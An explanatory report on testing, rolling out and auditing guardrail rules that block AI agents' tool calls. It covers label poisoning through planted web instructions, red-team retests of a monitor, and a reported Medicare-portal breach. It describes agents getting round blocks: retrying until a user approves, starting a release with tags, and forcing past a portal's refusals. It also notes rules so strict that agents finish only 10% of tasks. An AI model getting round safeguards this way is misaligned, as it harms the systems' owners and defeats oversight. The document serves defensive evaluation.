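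In one run, a developer corrected PolicyBank's literal reading of the airline's insurance rule, and the program then made the rule too broad, extending refunds beyond health and weather reasons. As a result, the agent approved a cancellation that didn't qualify. The program narrowed the rule to unforeseen circumstances after receiving feedback on that approval, which it got only because a developer was checking approvals as well as refusals.

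ActGov's protections are much stronger. Its instructions limit how many rules one patch may add or modify, and forbid exceptions written for a single test case. A patch may use evidence from attacks only to remove or restrict permissions. A solver then searches for any combination of recorded facts under which the rules would violate a safety requirement. If it finds none, the rules satisfy every requirement that has been written down, provided the recorded facts are correct. An administrator reviews the result, and the rules stay fixed after deployment.

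On AgentDyn, a benchmark of long tasks in which attackers plant instructions, attacks succeeded in at most 0.7% of cases with ActGov, compared with 3.6% to 11.1% without a defense. With ActGov, the share of tasks completed when there was no attack stayed at 67% for Qwen3.6-flash but fell from 77% to 60% for DeepSeek-v4-pro. In a process run without an administrator, DeepSeek-v4-pro completed 53% of tasks under rules it had written itself and about 30% under rules written by either of two other models. These runs also used less training data and fewer rounds, so they don't isolate the value of human review.

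ActGov tends to err by blocking too much. When Zhang and colleagues applied rules developed on another benchmark to AgentDyn, no attack succeeded, but the agent completed only 10% of its tasks. A team that gives its agents new tools would have to develop the rules again with examples of legitimate uses of those tools.

SafeCoEvo both revises instructions and retrains the judging model. Over 1,024 tasks, 14.0% of runs had unsafe outcomes, compared with 24.1% for the strongest alternative, and the agent completed 76.1% of tasks, compared with 63.9%. Most of this gain came from the revised instructions, since SafeCoEvo without retraining had 18.0% unsafe outcomes and completed 75.2% of tasks. On ATBench, retraining lowered the judging model's miss rate from 27.2% to 24.5% but raised its false-positive rate from 10.4% to 11.7%. Retraining also makes changes harder to review, because people can't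 read a model's new weights the way they can read a new rule.

### If only blocked calls have labels

VEPA, PolicyBank, ActGov and SafeCoEvo all learn from mistaken approvals as well as mistaken refusals. AgentGuardian needs no labels, but it treats every recorded call as acceptable. A real block log has labels only for blocked calls, so it lacks the labeled mistaken approvals that the first four programs learn from.

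Of the twenty blocked pushes to `api-docs`, 15 were false positives and five were correct blocks. If a program like VEPA received only these labels, it might propose a rule that allows any push that contains no secret, overwrites nothing and doesn't go to a publication branch. This rule would fix all 15 false positives and still block the other five pushes. With 15 supporting cases and no contradicting ones, it would also pass the evidence test and take effect immediately.

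The rule would let agents push private code to a stranger's server. The verifier would reject the rule only if another rule still blocked such pushes, and the same patch could rewrite that other rule. The regression score would reveal the problem only if the log contained a correctly blocked push to a stranger's server, and a company whose agents had never attempted one would have no such record.

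In their survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, Zhou and Zhang (2026) recommend examining both what agents did and what unauthorised effects remain possible. For a proposed rule, this means listing the actions it would newly permit, including those not in the log.

One-sided labels also make it hard to remove a rule that allows calls it should block. Once the rule is active, those calls no longer enter the block log, so the program receives no evidence against it. But a rule that blocks too much produces a new labeled case with every mistaken block, so the program would soon remove it.

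Suppose agents make 1,000 calls a month under the new rule and 10% of them are harmful. If the team labels only blocked calls, the estimated median error rate stays at 4.2%, based on the original 15 cases, while about 100 harmful calls get through each month. If the team also labeled a random 5% of the allowed calls, it would expect 45 supporting cases and five contradictions in the first month. The median would rise to about 8.5%, and VEPA would deactivate the rule.

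VEPA scored 0.79 with labels for 5% of cases and 0.86 with labels for half, which suggests that a small sample of labels can be useful. But those labels came at random from both allowed and refused events. Nguyen and colleagues didn't test a program that receives labels only for refusals, so a team whose feedback comes entirely from a block log shouldn't rely on their result.

### Wrong and planted feedback

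Labels can also be wrong. When Nguyen and colleagues flipped 10% of them at random, VEPA's score fell from 0.86 to 0.81, still ahead of the alternatives. However, the evidence test should work badly with this many wrong labels. A perfect rule would appear to be wrong 10% of the time, so as its cases accumulated, its median error rate would settle near 10%, twice the limit. Only rules with few cases, or rules that the program had rewritten to avoid the flipped labels, would stay active. VEPA might then cover fewer events, but this wouldn't show in the score, which excludes uncovered events, and Nguyen and colleagues don't report coverage for this run.

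Human labelers may well disagree on more than 5% of blocks. A team using VEPA's limit would have to settle disputed cases first, or labeling errors could cause good rules to lose their authority.

Deliberately planted labels are more dangerous than random ones because they can all support the same rule. In one test of planted labels, Nguyen and colleagues corrupted 10% of the observed labels, choosing only cases of prompt injection. VEPA's final score was 0.83, compared with 0.81 for the best alternative and 0.78 for LiSA. This is mildly encouraging, but the score covers every kind of event, so it doesn't show how many prompt injections VEPA allowed after the corruption, which is what an attacker would care about.

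At VEPA's default setting, an attacker needs 13 false "allow" labels and no correct label that contradicts them. Random errors would almost never produce that pattern, but an attacker might if the program treated users' approvals as labels. Instructions planted in a popular web page could lead agents in 13 sessions to request the same upload. Since users approve nearly every permission prompt, the program could then create a rule that allows the upload without asking anyone.

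Even without an attacker, an agent can influence the feedback. It can retry a blocked action until the user approves it, and each approval would count as another supporting case. The agent also writes much of the text that VEPA's language model uses to fill in the event's fields. If the model records an action as authorised because the agent claimed it was, a rule that allows authorised actions will let it through every time. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees apply only after the fields are filled in, and recommend filling in more of them directly from trusted records. Choi and colleagues leave noisy and hostile feedback to future work.

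ActGov's rule that attack evidence may only restrict permissions is a good defense against planted approvals. An attacker could still try to make the program block useful work, for example by staging attacks that resemble ordinary invoices, but the harmless tasks in the development set should expose some of that damage before deployment. A program that keeps learning in production could similarly tighten permissions on weak evidence, such as a user's complaint, but loosen them only on labels from people who have checked the case and whose verdicts the agent can't influence.

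## Testing a changed rule before it is enforced

A changed rule can fix the false positives that prompted it and still let through actions its author didn't think of. Tests for such mistakes take from a few seconds to several weeks. It makes sense to run the quickest ones first, since any test may show that the rule needs more revision.

The following example, with invented numbers, covers all of them. A company's agents push code with a tool that records the repository, who can read it, the branch, and whether the push overwrites history. The current rule lets an agent push only to the repository it is working in, and only if the push doesn't overwrite history. This blocks many harmless pushes to the company's other repositories. The rule also lets agents push to release branches. Those pushes start the delivery of a new version to customers, which the company wants only people to do. The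 team's first draft of a new rule allows pushes to every repository the company owns and blocks pushes to any branch whose name starts with `release`.

### Must-block and must-allow cases

The easiest test is a list of calls, each marked with an agreed decision to allow or block it, which the team runs after every edit. Past incidents and blocks that reviewers have ruled on are good sources. The list needs calls that should be allowed as well as calls that should be blocked, because a rule that blocks everything would pass every must-block case. Pairs that differ in one respect are best. For example, Anthropic describes an agent that tried to assign a role with full administrative control when the user had asked for read-only billing access. The rule should block that call but allow the same call with the read-only role.

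In the example, the team tests the first draft of the rule on 40 cases, and it fails one. The draft allows a push that overwrites history in another repository, because the team had banned overwriting only in the agent's own. The team extends the ban to other repositories, and all 40 cases pass. This proves that the rule gives the correct result for those 40 calls, but not for any others.

Codex's experimental rule format includes a test of this kind. According to OpenAI's *Rules*, each rule can list commands it must match and commands it must not match, and Codex checks these examples when it loads the rule. A separate command shows the decision a set of rule files would produce for any given command.

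Different ways of writing the same action make useful test cases. Codex splits a simple chain such as `git add . && rm -rf /` into two commands and checks each against the rules. If a script contains a wildcard or a variable, Codex treats the whole script as one command that starts with `bash`. A rule that forbids commands starting with `rm` would therefore catch the deletion in the simple chain but not `rm -rf *` inside such a script.

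Some harmful actions take several calls, as when an agent writes a script and then runs it. Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) raises the question of whether a guardrail should step in when the agent introduces a risky change or only when it executes or publishes the change. The team has to decide this before it writes the test case. Otherwise, a sensible block at the later step will count as a failure.

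### Replay over recorded calls

In a replay, the team runs the changed policy over recorded calls and looks at the decisions that differ. On 20,000 pushes from the last three months, the corrected draft changes 330 decisions. People judge each of them against the intended policy:

| Change in decision | Pushes | New decision right | New decision wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked before, allowed now | 270 | 262 | 8 |
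| Allowed before, blocked now | 60 | 14 | 46 |

Both rules treat the other 19,670 pushes alike, so nobody has to judge those to compare the rules (though both rules may be wrong about some of them). The change in the number of mistakes is

regressions − repairs = (8 + 46) − (262 + 14) = −222

The team then reads the 54 regressions. All 46 new false positives are pushes to a branch called `release-notes`, so the team changes the pattern to `release/`. The eight newly missed actions were pushes to a repository that outside contractors can read, so the team excludes other repositories with outside members. This second draft gets all 330 pushes right, but the team wrote it to fit them, so a month of records that nobody consulted while drafting would be a fairer test.

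A replay needs records of allowed calls as well as blocked ones. With only a block log, the team would have found the 270 pushes in the table's first row but none of the 60 in the second.

It also needs the facts as they stood at the time. Auto mode's reviewer now checks whether a push's destination is public or private, which an old record may not include. If the team looks it up today, the answer may be different, and the decision could change for a reason unrelated to the new rule.

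Some products have replay built in. Speakeasy's *Guardrails* describes a product that scans agents' sessions and lets users write a guardrail in plain language for a model to apply. Before turning the guardrail on, the user picks recent sessions, sees which ones the model would flag, and marks each verdict right or wrong. The marks are saved with the policy, so the next wording is tested on the same sessions. However, a user who keeps rewording the guardrail until every verdict is right may only have fitted it to a handful of sessions.

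### When the same call gets different answers

A model-based reviewer's answers can vary because a language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, and the program running it usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. If "block" has a probability of 80% for a borderline push, about one review in five will allow it. Speakeasy's users can reduce this randomness with a setting called temperature. Even at the lowest temperature, small rounding differences between runs can change a very close decision, and a consistent answer can still be wrong.

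This variation makes a replay harder to read. Nguyen and colleagues cite it, along with the cost of re-running the model, as a reason to prefer formal rules. If a reviewer blocks a call with probability p, two independent reviews disagree with probability

2p(1 − p)

For p = 80%, this is 32%. If 400 of the 20,000 recorded pushes were this borderline, a replay would show about 128 changed decisions even if nobody had edited the rules. The team can measure this noise by replaying the old policy twice and counting the differences.

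The team can then run each call whose result changed another ten times under each policy. If the reviewer blocks a push eight times under the old policy and seven under the new one, the change probably didn't affect that push, but a drop from nine blocks to one is almost certainly due to the change. The original run shouldn't count towards these totals, because the team picked the call for its unusual result.

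Must-block cases need repeated runs as well. A reviewer that misses a certain case 5% of the time will pass a single test 95% of the time and ten in a row about 60% of the time. To show with 95% confidence that the miss rate for that case is below 5%, the team needs 59 runs without a miss, which is probably worth doing only for actions such as deleting the production database. The guardrail could also take a majority vote of three reviews in production. This would raise an 80% chance of a block to about 90%, but it would triple the cost of review and would not help with cases the reviewer usually gets wrong.

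### Formal comparison

Replay can find only differences that came up in the records. If both policies consist of fixed rules, a solver can search for differences among all possible requests. It looks for a request e such that

old(e) = deny and new(e) = permit

If there is none, the solver has proved that the change grants nothing new. Swapping "deny" and "permit" finds what the change newly blocks.

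*Verification and Change-Impact Analysis of Access-Control Policies* (Fisler, Krishnamurthi and colleagues, 2005) presents Margrave, a tool that lists all the differences between two versions of a policy. In the paper's example, someone adds teaching assistants to a university's rules about grades and carelessly gives them the same rights as faculty. The comparison lists eight newly permitted requests, four of which involve the official grades that only faculty should assign. A reviewer can spot the mistake by reading the list, even if the team never wrote a formal requirement about those grades.

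Such lists can include combinations that a tester would probably not think of. In an example from Racket's *The Margrave Tool for Policy Analysis*, two versions of a conference's rules give different results for a reviewer who is assigned a paper and has a conflict of interest with it.

In the push example, the repository can be the agent's own, another of the company's or an outsider's. The other four facts are whether the repository is public, whether it has outside members, whether the branch is for releases, and whether the push overwrites history. Together these make 48 combinations. The second draft newly blocks four, all release pushes in the agent's own repository. It newly permits two, both ordinary pushes to another of the company's repositories with no outside members. The repository is private in one case and public in the other. Permitting the public case is a mistake, since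 anyone can read a public repository without being a member. No agent had ever attempted such a push, so the replay could not have revealed the problem. The team now requires that the other repository be private.

Cedar, a language from Amazon Web Services (AWS) for writing permissions, has tools for this kind of comparison, but they report less than Margrave does. The tool in AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* gives one of four results for each kind of request: the new policy is equivalent, more permissive, less permissive or incomparable. In AWS's example, a photo-sharing service lets people view their own photos and any public photo. A developer splits this rule into three shorter ones, including one that blocks access to private photos. The tool reports that the new version is less permissive, because owners can no longer view their private photos.

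The push rule would be classed as "incomparable" because it loosens one thing and tightens another, and that result wouldn't point to public repositories. *SymCert* (Torlak, 2026) describes Cedar checks that return either a proof or one concrete counterexample. On eight published sets of example policies, the median query took less than 40 milliseconds to solve. The team could check whether the old policy allows everything the new one does. If the counterexample is a push to a private repository, which the team intended to allow, the team can exclude such pushes and repeat the check until it returns a push to a public repository.

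None of this works for rules written in prose, such as auto mode's. Even with the proof, the rule will allow a push to a public repository if the company's inventory wrongly lists that repository as private.

### Log-only mode

In log-only mode, a rule checks live calls and records what it would do, but doesn't affect them. The idea long predates AI agents. SELinux has a permissive mode that logs the actions its policy would deny but allows them to proceed. Similarly, a website can use a Content Security Policy to tell browsers where a page may load scripts from. In report-only mode, the browser loads a forbidden script anyway and sends the site a report. A site can enforce one policy while testing a stricter one in report-only mode.

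Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, a service for running agents, works similarly. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) describes a gateway that checks each tool call against Cedar policies stored outside the agent's code. According to AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode*, a team can switch a single policy or the whole set to log-only. AgentCore counts how often a log-only policy matches a call and, separately, how often it would have changed the decision. AWS calls the second count the key signal and writes that a sustained zero means enforcing the policy "will not block current traffic". That is reasonable, but two weeks of traffic can miss a job that runs once a quarter. The team should also check AgentCore's count of incomplete evaluations, since these can cause the second count to miss changed decisions.

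AgentCore compares each log-only policy with the active ones but not with other log-only policies, which can mislead a team that tests two at once. Suppose the push change has one policy that permits pushes to the company's other repositories and another that forbids pushes to public ones. The forbidding policy will show no changed decisions for those repositories, because the active rules already block every push to them. The team might drop it as unnecessary, and the permitting policy, once active, would then allow pushes to the public repositories.

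Log-only mode also helps with guardrails that score each call and block those above a threshold. AWS suggests collecting scores for days or weeks, labeling a sample from the high, middle and low ranges, and choosing the threshold from those labels. According to its documentation, the score metric covers policies that matched, so a team may need to start with a low threshold to see the lower scores.

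In the example, the third draft runs in log-only mode for two weeks, covering 3,000 pushes. It would have allowed 41 pushes that the current rule blocked, and blocked nine that the current rule allowed. Seven of those nine come from a data team that began using agents after the recorded period and names its branches `release/` when a dataset is finished. Nothing in that team's repository goes to customers, so the rule's authors exempt it.

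Anthropic's configuration reference for auto mode doesn't describe a log-only mode. For a fixed rule, a team can build one with a hook that logs what the rule would do but never blocks anything.

If a rule is meant to stop damage that is already happening, the damage continues during the trial, so it may be better to enforce the rule at once and fix its false positives afterwards.

### What the agent would have done next

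Neither replay nor log-only mode shows what the agent would have done after the new rule made a different decision from the old one. Suppose the two rules agree on the first ten calls of a session and disagree on the eleventh. The record shows what the agent did after the old rule's decision, so the calls from the twelfth onwards might not have happened under the new rule.

For example, an agent pushed to `release/4.2` and then told the user that the release had begun. The new rule would block the push, and the agent might then ask the user what to do or start the release some other way. Anthropic reports that after a block Claude usually finds a safer route or asks the user, but the recorded session contains neither because the push was allowed.

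The problem also affects rules that become looser. If the old rule blocked a push and the agent retried it three times, replay under the new rule shows four decisions changing from blocked to allowed. Had the new rule been in force, the first push would have gone through and the agent would not have retried. SELinux's permissive mode has the opposite problem. A program that would have stopped at its first denial continues and triggers more, so the log may contain denials that would not occur under enforcement. It's safest to count only the first changed decision in each session.

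### Enforcement for a small share of sessions

To see what agents do after a new block, the team has to apply the changed rule, either by rerunning recorded tasks in a copy of the environment or by enforcing it in a small share of real sessions. Each session should use one version of the rule throughout, because a block affects the rest of the session. The team should choose the real sessions at random, since people who volunteer for a trial may be more careful than their colleagues.

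Speakeasy recommends logging for a broad audience first, then warning or blocking for a smaller audience, and gradually expanding the smaller audience. Its product selects the audience by person or role. Choosing people this way is practical, but differences between the groups may come from their work as much as from the rule.

In the example, the team enforces the rule in 2,000 of 40,000 sessions, and the rule blocks release pushes in 12 of them. In eight of those sessions the agent asks the user what to do, and in one it gives up. In the other three, it attaches a version tag to the code, which the company's delivery system also treats as the start of a release. With so few cases, the true share of workarounds could be from about 5% to 57%, but one case is enough to show that an agent can use tags to get around the rule, so the team extends the rule to cover them.

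A small trial is much less likely to reveal rare harm. If the rule lets through one disastrous push in every 10,000 sessions, the chance of seeing one in 2,000 sessions is only about 18%. Any damage would also be real, so the team needs to be able to revert the change quickly. In AgentCore, switching a policy from active to log-only takes effect within seconds.

### Held-out attacks and the Apollo Research retest

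None of the earlier tests includes someone trying to get past the rule. Outside testers can write attacks, but the team may fix only the ones it has seen, so the testers should keep some back. Suppose they write 200 attacks on the push rule and share half. Before any fixes, 30 attacks in each half succeed. Afterwards, 5 of the shared attacks and 18 of the held-out ones succeed. The rule now misses about 18% of new attacks of the same sort, down from 30%. The rate on the shared half is lower, at 5%, mostly because the team patched the attacks it was shown.

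Anthropic and Apollo Research followed this procedure with auto mode in a two-week pilot. Apollo inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions, using three datasets that covered broad failures, attempts to send data out, and safety-related threats. It gave Anthropic a set of successful attacks with recommendations. Anthropic then gave the reviewer more context, including whether a repository is public and rules for handling data. On attacks held out from Anthropic, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those it had caught. Across the shared and held-out sets combined, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

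The result on the held-out attacks is good evidence that the changes did more than patch the examples Apollo had shared. The 7% is less informative, because it includes the shared attacks. If the held-out set also began at a 12% miss rate, the other two figures imply that it ended at about

0.12 × 0.5 + 0.88 × 0.02 = 7.8%

The difference is small and could be due to rounding, but the held-out rate alone would be the better number to publish. These figures come from Anthropic, since Apollo's account gives none. Anthropic doesn't report how the changes affected the false-positive rate. A reviewer that blocked more calls overall would also catch more attacks, so the retest can't show whether auto mode became better at telling harmful calls from harmless ones.

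Synthetic attacks don't measure the miss rate on real traffic. That rate could be lower than 7%, because Apollo designed its attacks to find weaknesses and Anthropic describes them as more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted. It could also be higher, because ordinary overreach can be harder to recognise than an attack. The same testers wrote both sets, so the held-out attacks probably resemble the shared ones more than attacks written by other people would.

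An attack test can also be a poor measure of a reviewer if the agent resists the attacks by itself. In the July evaluation that Anthropic commissioned, Trajectory Labs tried 72 attacks ten times each, and none succeeded against three Claude models with auto mode on. But with permission checks off, the average success rate against the latest Claude models was only 0.09%, so the reviewer had almost nothing to catch. Repeating each attack ten times helps to detect inconsistent answers, but the sample is still only 72 different attacks, so even with no successes, up to about 4% of similar attacks might work.

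Apollo expects to run new campaigns when developers release new versions of their monitors or when models become more dangerous. Each campaign will need some new attacks, because a developer who revises a monitor in response to its score on a held-out set starts to fit the monitor to that set, even without seeing the attacks in it.

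## Who reviews the log, how often and how much of it

A rule can pass every test and still go wrong after a month in use, so someone has to keep reading its log. This works best with three people: the rule's author, an adjudicator who judges whether its blocks were correct, and an independent checker who tests the work of both.

A rule's author knows what it was for and may read an unclear block as a success. After months of judging one rule, an adjudicator may come to share the author's view of it. The checker corrects for this by judging some of the same blocks without seeing the earlier verdicts. The checker also confirms that recorded cases support each rule change and looks for blocks missing from the log. Older security practice separates roles in a similar way. SP 800-53, the catalogue of controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), advises that the people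 who administer access controls shouldn't also administer audits.

A small company may have to borrow its checker from another team for a few days each quarter. It should at least not leave a guardrail's evaluation to the people who favour it. Vorwerck says the count of sessions with denials at Gusto came from Martin Emde's team. Emde uses auto mode daily and recommends it in the same article, so someone outside his team should judge whether the denials were correct.

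Claude Code's settings allow only part of this division. Developers can't change the rules their company manages centrally, but they can add their own. A developer who adds an exception after a block both judges the block and writes the rule, with nobody else involved. Developers who add a rule to a section can also turn off that section's built-in rules, including the one against sending data to outsiders. Putting the `$defaults` marker in the managed settings should prevent this, because developers can't remove entries those settings provide. The checker should still collect the rules in force from a sample of machines.

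### What should start a review

A schedule limits how long a problem can go unnoticed. If a monthly review catches a problem, it does so after 15 days on average, and a quarterly review takes about 45. Some events shouldn't wait that long:

| Trigger | What to read | What the review should produce |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule | A random sample of blocks and allowed calls | Precision with its margin of error, missed actions found, and policy questions for the rule's author |
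| New agent or reviewer model | Results on the fixed test set, then the first 100 blocks | A list of changed decisions, with a verdict on each |
| New tool | Every block that involves it for two weeks, and a sample of its allowed calls | New test cases and any missing trusted destinations |
| Incident | The whole session, and similar calls in other sessions | The layer that allowed the call, a must-block test, and a list of people to notify |
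| Burst of blocks in one session | The whole session, including what the agent did after the last block | A verdict on whether the agent found a way around the rule |

Three or more blocks in one session count as a burst. If each call had an independent 0.4% chance of being blocked by mistake, only about one in 6,500 sessions of 26 calls would contain a burst. The blocks in a burst therefore usually have a common cause, such as an unlisted repository or an agent that keeps trying other routes. A reviewer can recognise an unlisted repository in a minute, but an agent that keeps trying other routes may need urgent attention.

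A review can reasonably end with no change to the rules. The adjudicator should record that decision and the reason for it, or the next person will investigate the same blocks again.

### How many blocks to read

To estimate precision, the adjudicator judges a random sample of blocks. At 95% confidence, the number needed is about

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / e²

where p is the precision and e is the acceptable margin of error. Nobody knows p in advance, so the safe choice is 50%, which gives the largest n. An estimate within five percentage points then takes 384 blocks.

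| Margin of error | Blocks needed if precision is 50% | Blocks needed if precision is 17% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 1,067 | 602 |
| 5 points | 384 | 217 |
| 10 points | 96 | 54 |

Ten points is often good enough. A team that wants to know whether most blocks are mistakes doesn't need to tell 17% from 22%.

The number of blocks to review depends little on the size of the log. It falls from 384 to 357 for a log of 5,000 blocks and stays at 384 for a million. Only small logs require much less reading, for example 132 blocks out of 200.

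It's tempting to pick sessions at random and read every block in them, since the adjudicator then has to understand fewer conversations. But blocks in the same session tend to get the same verdict, so each one adds less information. If sessions have m blocks each and the correlation between their verdicts is r, the sample has to grow by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)r

With three blocks per session and a correlation of 0.5, the sample doubles to 768.

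These numbers are for the whole log. If the team wants to estimate the precision of each of ten rules to within ten percentage points, it needs to review about 96 blocks per rule, or 960 in all.

The adjudicator should read every block from a rule that rarely fires but guards against severe harm. Suppose a rule against deleting production databases accounts for 12 of the 15,000 blocks in a quarter. A random sample of 384 would contain none of the 12 about 73% of the time. A correct block means that an agent nearly deleted a database, and someone should find out why. Mistaken blocks also need review because they may lead an engineer to request an exception that removes the protection.

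### Two labels for the same block

In double labelling, a second adjudicator judges a random part of the sample without seeing the first verdicts, and the team calculates Cohen's kappa from the paired verdicts.

Kappa is uncertain when it comes from a small sample. Suppose two adjudicators each call 83% of blocks false positives and agree on 90 of 100. Kappa is about 0.65, but its 95% interval runs from roughly 0.44 to 0.85. With 50 blocks and the same rates, the interval would run from about 0.35 to 0.94. Having both adjudicators label a hundred blocks can show that they read the policy differently, but not that their agreement has improved slightly since last quarter.

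A larger sample doesn't remove labelling errors. If true precision is 17% and adjudicators mislabel 5% of the correct blocks and 5% of the mistaken ones, measured precision will be about 20%. Kappa also doesn't detect mistakes that both adjudicators make, and two people who learned the policy from the same author may make the same ones. This is a good reason to bring in the outside checker.

The disagreements are often more useful than the score, because the rule's author can settle them and add the answers to the written policy.

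### One quarter at a company with 5,000 blocks a month

Suppose a company's guardrail blocks 5,000 actions a month, counting an action and its retries as one. The plan below uses assumed review times per case, which a team should replace with its own after timing its first twenty cases.

| Work | Who | Cases | Minutes each | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 130 random blocks a month | Adjudicator | 390 | 5 | 32.5 |
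| Judge some of them again | Second adjudicator | 120 | 5 | 10 |
| Settle disagreements | Both adjudicators | 12 | 15 | 3 |
| Read every block by a severe rule | Adjudicator | 40 | 15 | 10 |
| Judge a sample of allowed calls | Adjudicator | 600 | 5 | 50 |
| Review events such as a new model | Author and adjudicator | 4 | 180 | 12 |
| Judge cases again without seeing the verdicts | Checker | 60 | 10 | 10 |
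| Compare rule changes with the evidence | Checker | 10 | 30 | 5 |
| Write and discuss the quarterly report | Everyone | 1 | 720 | 12 |
| Total | | | | 144.5 |

This is about 11 hours a week, or just over a quarter of a full-time job. Reading every block would take 1,250 hours, the work of more than two people.

The 390 blocks sampled each quarter are enough to estimate precision to within five percentage points. The 130 sampled each month narrow it to within about nine, which is enough to notice a large drop. The adjudicator should draw the sample with a program and record its random seed, so that the checker can confirm that nobody left out awkward cases.

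Reviewing the allowed calls takes a third of the time, but it gives the company its only estimate of what its guardrail misses. If time is short, accepting a ten-point margin on precision would be better than skipping these calls, and would save about 24 hours.

### The Medicare portal

An OpenAI model's intrusion into an Australian government website shows how long a harmful action can go unnoticed. In June 2026 OpenAI asked an experimental model about government spending on skin medicines in Victoria. According to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), the model was running internally without the full safeguards of OpenAI's public products. It found a way into the non-public part of a Medicare statistics portal, where it ran commands and opened internal files. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached patient records.

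Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the delay from emails tabled in Australia's parliament. The access happened early on 19 June in Australia, when it was still 18 June in the United States.

| Event | Australian date | Days since access |
|---|---|---|
| The agent opens files on the portal | 19 June | 0 |
| OpenAI's security team has documented the access | By 12 August | 54 |
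| OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs the portal | 10 September | 83 |
| Services Australia notices the email | 11 September | 84 |
| Services Australia confirms the vulnerability | 15 September | 88 |

A review of blocked calls might not have found this, because the commands ran. The refusals the agent met came from the portal. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes Prime Minister Anthony Albanese, who described "blocks which were clearly coming back" and said the agent had found a way around them. In an agent's own records, refusals like these would probably look like ordinary tool errors. A useful trigger for review would therefore be a series of refusals by an outside system followed by a success on the same system.

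Random sampling would have been almost no help. OpenAI's later search covered billions of runs, so a sample of 600 would have had less than a one-in-a-million chance of including this one. The portal's owner could also have noticed the breach. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Albanese said investigators would look into why government systems had failed to detect it.

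OpenAI began its search only after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. The 54 days before the finding are close to the 45 that a quarterly review would take on average, so the delay is roughly what one would expect from a company with nothing to prompt an earlier review. The next 29 days are harder to excuse, because OpenAI already had the finding and hadn't told the people affected. When it did tell them, it wrote to an address meant for tips from the public.

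The first notice was also inaccurate, despite the delay. The email reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, but 18 days later the company listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved, according to IT-Online. OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told an Australian inquiry that "it is better to inform, even with partial information", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*. He also promised immediate notification and more monitoring during training.

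Australia's deputy prime minister called the impact relatively minor. But *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports two more delays, in incidents that OpenAI rated critical and didn't discover or disclose until months later.

### Auditing the design of rules and their operation

A well-designed rule can still fail because somebody switched it off. Auditors therefore examine design and operation separately. In SOC 2, a widely used framework for auditing service companies, a Type 1 report covers whether controls are suitably designed on a given date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked throughout a period, often six or twelve months. AS 2201, the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board's standard for auditing controls over financial reporting, makes the same distinction.

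Suppose a rule lets agents push code only to the company's private repositories. An auditor checks its design by asking whether it would prevent leaks if the guardrail applied it exactly as written. The auditor examines the intended policy, the rule's text, its test cases and, for a fixed rule, a formal comparison of versions. The auditor might notice that the rule ignores private repositories with outside members, even if no agent has ever pushed to one.

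To check the rule's operation, the auditor finds out whether it was in force on every machine, every day. Suppose an engineer put the rule in log-only mode on 3 August to fix a bug and forgot to turn blocking back on until the 17th. The block log would show no blocks by this rule for those two weeks, just as it would if no agent had tried a forbidden push. So the auditor also needs daily records of each machine's settings. If the auditor picks 59 combinations of machine and day at random and the rule was active in all of them, the auditor can be 95% confident that it was inactive less than 5% of the time.

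AS 2201 ranks re-performance, in which the auditor carries out the control again, as stronger evidence than asking staff, watching them work or reading their documents. With good records, an outside auditor can re-perform a fair amount:

| Part of the process | What the auditor can repeat |
|---|---|
| Fixed rules | Run recorded calls through the version in force that day, and expect identical decisions |
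| Sampling | Draw the sample again from the recorded seed |
| Adjudication | Judge a sample without seeing the verdicts, and calculate kappa |
| Reported rates | Recalculate them from the labels |
| Model-based reviewer | Run recorded inputs several times and compare how often it blocks, if the same model is still available |

The model-based reviewer is the weak point in an audit. Anthropic selects the model behind auto mode, so a customer can't promise an auditor access to an earlier version, and an entry that reads only "Blocked by classifier" gives the auditor no reasoning to check. To look for actions the reviewer should have blocked but didn't, the auditor needs records of allowed calls or permission to plant test cases during the audit period.

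### What law and standards require

None of the main texts gives companies instructions for reviewing blocked agent actions. The EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring the log itself, but only for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. A coding agent that a company uses for its own programming would usually not count as high-risk.

According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, the Act requires such systems to allow "automatic recording of events (logs) over the lifetime of the system". The logs must cover events relevant to identifying risks and to monitoring, both by the provider after sale and by the organisation that uses the system. Article 12 doesn't mention blocked actions, although a block could be relevant to identifying a risk. Its only detailed list of what to log, which the Future of Life Institute's *Article 12* reproduces, is for remote biometric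 identification and includes the time of each use and the people who verified the result.

Article 12 requires systems to be able to record logs. Article 19 requires providers to keep the automatically generated logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Article 26 sets the same minimum for organisations that use the systems and also requires them to monitor operation. Neither article mentions blocked actions or sets a sample size for review. Claude Code deletes transcripts after 30 days by default, which would be too soon for any transcript that formed part of such a log.

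The EU postponed these duties in 2026. According to the Future of Life Institute's note on the Act, they now apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products covered by Annex I.

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) argues that records of inputs, outputs, tool calls and model versions are insufficient for high-risk work that people and AI do together, because many failures come from breakdowns in delegation and oversight. Regulators may not accept this reading of the law, but the point holds for judging blocks, because reviewers often can't judge a blocked tool call without seeing the user's request.

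NIST's SP 800-53 is more direct about reading logs. Control AU-6 requires an organisation to review audit records for inappropriate or unusual activity at a frequency it chooses, report the findings, and adjust the amount of review when risk changes. AU-11 requires it to set a retention period. Neither control mentions tool calls blocked by a guardrail. The closest match in the catalogue is the guidance to AU-2, which lists failed logons and failed accesses as examples of events to log. In 2025 NIST proposed adapting these controls for AI systems, including single agents and groups of agents, but the proposal outlined the planned work and set no procedure for reviewing blocked actions.

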